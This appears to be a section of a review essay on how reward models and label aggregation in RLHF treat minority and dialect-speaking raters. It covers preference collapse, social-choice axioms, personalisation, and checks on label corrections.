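*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. When the researchers told raters a tweet's likely dialect, the raters became less likely to call it offensive. The tweets had not changed, so at least some of the original labels were misreadings. A correction that pulls dissenters towards the majority would have reinforced those misreadings.

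*Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were also biased against African American Language. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared scores for paired texts with the same meaning in the dialect and in standard English. Eight reward models scored the two versions differently on average, while two showed no clear difference. Which version scored higher depended on the task, so adding a fixed number of points to every text in the dialect would make some of the errors worse.

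### Shrinkage and accuracy weights

Partial pooling pulls estimates toward the average most strongly for raters with few scores. The PRISM raters whom Raj analysed had given between 6 and 144 scores each. If a rater's views put their scores 20 points below average, his method will on average estimate a difference of −11 points if they gave 6 scores and −19 if they gave 144.

This caution is sensible for an individual, because six scores are weak evidence, but the errors don't average out across a group whose members share a deviation. Suppose 50 members of a community each give six scores and all share the deviation of −20. The expected estimate for each is −11, so the estimate for the community is also about −11, even though its 300 scores together would give the average deviation with a standard error of only about 1.4 points. Pulling members' estimates towards their own group's average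 would avoid most of this error, but the developer would have to know who belongs to the group.

Accuracy weights work against dissenters even on items where they are the majority. Suppose the members of a group disagree with the inferred labels often enough that their estimated accuracy is 70%, while other raters have 90%. If three members choose answer B and two other raters choose A, the votes for B have a total weight of 2.54 and those for A have 4.39, so the model gives A a probability of 86%. If a member dissents so often that their estimated accuracy falls below 50%, their weight becomes negative.

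*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes majority voting as a way of silencing minority perspectives. The alternatives it lists include versions of Dawid-Skene that keep a probability for each label. However, these probabilities express uncertainty about one true label, not the share of people who hold each view. If ten raters with an accuracy of 80% split eight to two, the odds in favour of the majority's label are 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1. That label therefore gets a probability of 99.98%, even though a fifth of the raters disagreed.

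### A stable 80/20 split

A single reward loses a minority view even when the developer corrects nothing and every vote counts equally. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer answer A and 20% always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than B's. If both answers start out equally likely, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(β × 1.39) = 4^β. The assistant then gives answer A 80% of the time with β = 1 and 98.5% of the time with β = 3. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse".

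Even at β = 1, the assistant has no information about who is asking. A member of the smaller group still gets the wrong answer four times out of five, and a member of the larger group gets it one time in five. The reward assigns a single number to each answer, so it can't represent that different people want different things.

The 80/20 split also doesn't show how much the choice matters to the smaller group, which may find A unacceptable or may like both answers and slightly prefer B. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that earlier research on disagreement has not settled what pooled judgements measure when several answers are acceptable. Developers could ask raters whether the answer they didn't choose is also acceptable.

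In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied real disagreement among raters in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three raters each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. In 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, raters disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. The researchers trained one classifier on the majority's labels, one on the share of votes for each label, and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters, which they averaged into a single prediction.

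All three classifiers were 80% to 83% accurate on posts where the raters had agreed, but only 55% to 58% accurate on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be solved when collecting labels, because changing the training doesn't help. Their test can't fully support this, because it measured accuracy against a single label for each post, so a model that correctly predicted a minority's label would have counted as wrong. They also acknowledge that averaging the 106 outputs at the last step can remove the minority view again.

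Separate outputs did preserve some information. When the classifier trained on majority labels misclassified a post on the boundary between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%. The average was 50% for the classifier with separate outputs, which is closer to the appropriate level for a contested post.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, describes how a pooled reward model settles such conflicts. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that the model ranks answers by Borda count, their average share of wins. In the earlier example, 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A, so the compromise B beats the majority's favourite A.

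Developers can reverse this result without noticing, through a step that looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests and takes first place from the answer the 45 raters preferred, although they ranked A last.

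Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55 raters who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's score falls to 45%, C gets 50% and A wins with 55%. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider this less pressing than in elections, because raters see only a few of countless possible answers. They cite research on yes-or-no classification in which about 10% of raters had to act together to change a model substantially. If the same share applied to reward models, four of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors could have done so.

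Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users are well off and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%, average satisfaction rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

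No method can always recover average satisfaction from such comparisons, however many there are. But the same paper warns that giving more weight to strong feelings could let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

To measure how much satisfaction a pooled reward can lose, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, divide the best achievable average satisfaction by what a training method achieves in the worst case. They describe the reward model as serving a "mythical user" who best explains everybody's choices. Their bounds depend on s, which measures how sharply raters' choices follow their satisfaction. If each rater gives one comparison, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least about s/2. For standard RLHF, the ratio is at least about s when s is large, even if training can move the assistant any distance from its starting point. If the assistant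 has to stay near there, the ratio can grow exponentially with s.

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the assistant to do as well as possible in comparisons against any rival, achieves the best possible ratio of about s/2. But it doesn't protect a stable minority. If raters split 80/20 between two answers and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, Nash learning always gives the majority's answer.

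### When everyone's preference loses

Pareto optimality requires a ranking to put answer A above answer B when every rater prefers A. A reward model that could score each answer independently would always meet this requirement. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley-Terry training can violate Pareto optimality when rewards are linear, meaning that they are weighted sums of fixed features. Such rewards can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the ranking to follow the majority on every pair whenever a single ranking can do so.

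*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example like this one. Each answer has two features, and all raters give the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The reward model has to learn weights whose squares add up to 1.

| Answer | Features | Raters' score | Learned score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
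| B | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

All raters prefer C to B, but the reward model puts B above C. It learns weights of about 0.998 and 0.055 because, in the two comparisons involving A, the answers differ mostly in the first feature. Getting those comparisons right by a wide margin reduces the loss more than ordering the similar answers B and C correctly. Ordinary training doesn't limit the weights as this example does, but disagreement between raters has a similar effect, since large weights make the model's predictions confidently wrong for the raters who disagree with them.

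More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy found that the failure can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. For linear rewards, they found that Pareto optimality is restored in an idealised dataset whose comparisons cover all directions equally, but majority consistency can still fail.

These proofs show that violations are possible, not that they are common. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) looked for violations in real data with separate labels from each rater. A linear reward they designed to reduce violations had 16% fewer than one fitted with Bradley-Terry, which suggests that the choice of training method matters in practice.

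Pareto optimality protects only preferences that everyone shares, which are rare in a large pool of raters. Majority consistency guarantees that a stable minority loses every disputed pair. Dai and Fleisig point out that such axioms specify which kinds of agreement are important to respect, and they suggest also asking which kinds of disagreement are important.

### Whose satisfaction should count

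To compare the main positions, suppose the larger group rates its satisfaction with answer A at 10 points and with answer B at 0, while the smaller group does the reverse. Both groups rate a compromise answer, C, at 6.

| What the assistant does | Larger group (80%) | Smaller group (20%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives A | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Gives A 80% of the time and B 20% | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
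| Always gives C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gives each group its own favourite | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Majority rule and average satisfaction both favour A, and an ordinary reward model would too. The argument for averaging is that it counts everyone equally, and people who lose on one question may win on the next. But averaging works poorly for someone who keeps losing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user who is in the minority on formality, detail and communication style, and so gets an assistant that doesn't suit them on any of the three.

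Methods that protect the worst-off group, such as MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024), favour C. This can leave everyone else much worse off when the group is small. If it made up 1% of users, choosing C would lower the average from 9.9 to 6. The result also depends on how the developer divides users into groups, and the worst-off group could be a prejudiced bloc that dislikes respectful answers.

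A less demanding option is to maximise the product of people's satisfaction. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone 2 points, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the products for two people are 4 and 3, so the rule selects the answer that gives everyone 2. A developer who has only one comparison from each rater can't apply this rule, because an indifferent population and one split evenly between strong opposing preferences produce the same data. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart.

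Personalisation does best in the table, and it doesn't require people to agree on whose view should prevail. But the assistant has to know which group a user belongs to, and Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may reinforce what people already believe. It also can't settle decisions that apply to everybody, such as whether a platform removes a post. If the assistant doesn't know the user's group, it could show several answers side by side or draw on several reward models in proportion to the number of raters each represents.

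*Distributional Preference Learning* uses one model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The researchers trained reward models on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, then tested them on pairs of answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful content. A standard model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. A model that predicted a range did so in 32% of pairs when it used the average of the range, but in only 13% when it used a value near the bottom. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% in both cases, compared with 68% for the standard model. Scoring answers by the low end of their range protects people who strongly object, but it would also count against an answer that a minority needs and most people dislike, such as the one about the Pell Grant.

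People could also deliberate about the rules before anyone rates answers. They could decide, for example, that raters should judge a post by its meaning in its own dialect. Halpern and colleagues describe AI systems that help groups find shared positions, including a mediator called the Habermas machine. Deliberation addresses the first premise of the argument for correction, because it gives people a say in the target. But minorities can still be outvoted or absent when a group writes the rules.

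### Carelessness, manipulation and prejudice

Keeping every disagreement can preserve noise as well as minority views. If all raters prefer A but two in five click at random, the votes also split 80 to 20. A developer who trained a separate model for the apparent minority would be training it on noise. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether raters have stable preferences before they personalise anything. In a small survey, which they did not design as a controlled experiment, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores when only the surface wording of a prompt changed.

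Methods that protect dissenters also benefit raters who coordinate. Ten raters who arrange in advance to praise a product would give the same answers when asked again and agree with one another, so they would pass the tests that distinguish dissenters from careless raters. A developer needs other evidence, such as shared accounts or a sudden change in behaviour, to detect them.

Prejudice can be just as stable. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, raters who agreed more strongly with racist beliefs saw toxicity less often in anti-Black language and more often in African American English. But screening raters by their beliefs would remove little of the problem, because raters without such beliefs can also misread a dialect. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), the correlation between those beliefs and rating posts in African American English as racist was 0.089, so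 the beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation.

A rule about which judgements to correct is easier to defend than a rule about which raters to correct. If a developer decides that an answer's score should not depend on the race of the person it describes, they can change the race named in the answer and see which raters' scores change. The rule applies to raters in the majority as well as those in a minority bloc. The developer should state the principle of fairness behind the rule, because a rater's views can be unusual without being unfair.

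### Checks on a correction

A developer can measure who gains and who loses from a correction by comparing each group's labels with the final ones. Suppose 90% of raters belong to one group, whose agreement with the final labels rises from 90% to 92% after the correction. For the remaining 10%, agreement falls from 80% to 68%. Overall agreement still rises from 89% to 89.6%, so the usual summary would show an improvement. Raj recommends auditing minority raters when rare but real extremes matter.

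*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the rules that different groups of raters seem to follow. For most demographic groups, the researchers found rules that identify items that the majority had labelled safe but the group considered unsafe. Developers can use these rules to see what the disagreement is about, which they can't learn from a percentage.

Giving raters the information they may have missed helps distinguish misreading from a difference in values. A developer could tell them a post's dialect, as Sap and colleagues did, or point out the wrong dose to the nine raters who overlooked it. If they change their labels, the dissenter probably knew something they didn't. If they keep their labels, a difference in values or thresholds is more likely, though some people stick to a mistake.

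Raters can also mark the words that led to their decision. In HateXplain, 58% of rater pairs that disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive shared at least half of their marked words. Their marked words overlapped about as much as those of raters who agreed. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that inattentive reading doesn't explain the disagreement. But the posts are short, so some overlap would occur by chance, and with three raters per post, a single mistake can look like a different threshold.

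Before correcting anything, a developer can check whether pooled data conceal a conflict. The model that predicts a range of scores estimates how much of the variation in scores the answers explain. In one version, the estimate was 89% for comparisons about helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but 53% when the researchers combined them. A drop like this shows that something missing from the data affects the judgements, but not what it is.

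All these checks require the original labels and a record of who gave them. Muhumuza and colleagues could study the disputed posts only because HateXplain includes each rater's label. If a developer keeps only the corrected labels, nobody can later find out whose judgements changed or repeat the analysis with a different target.
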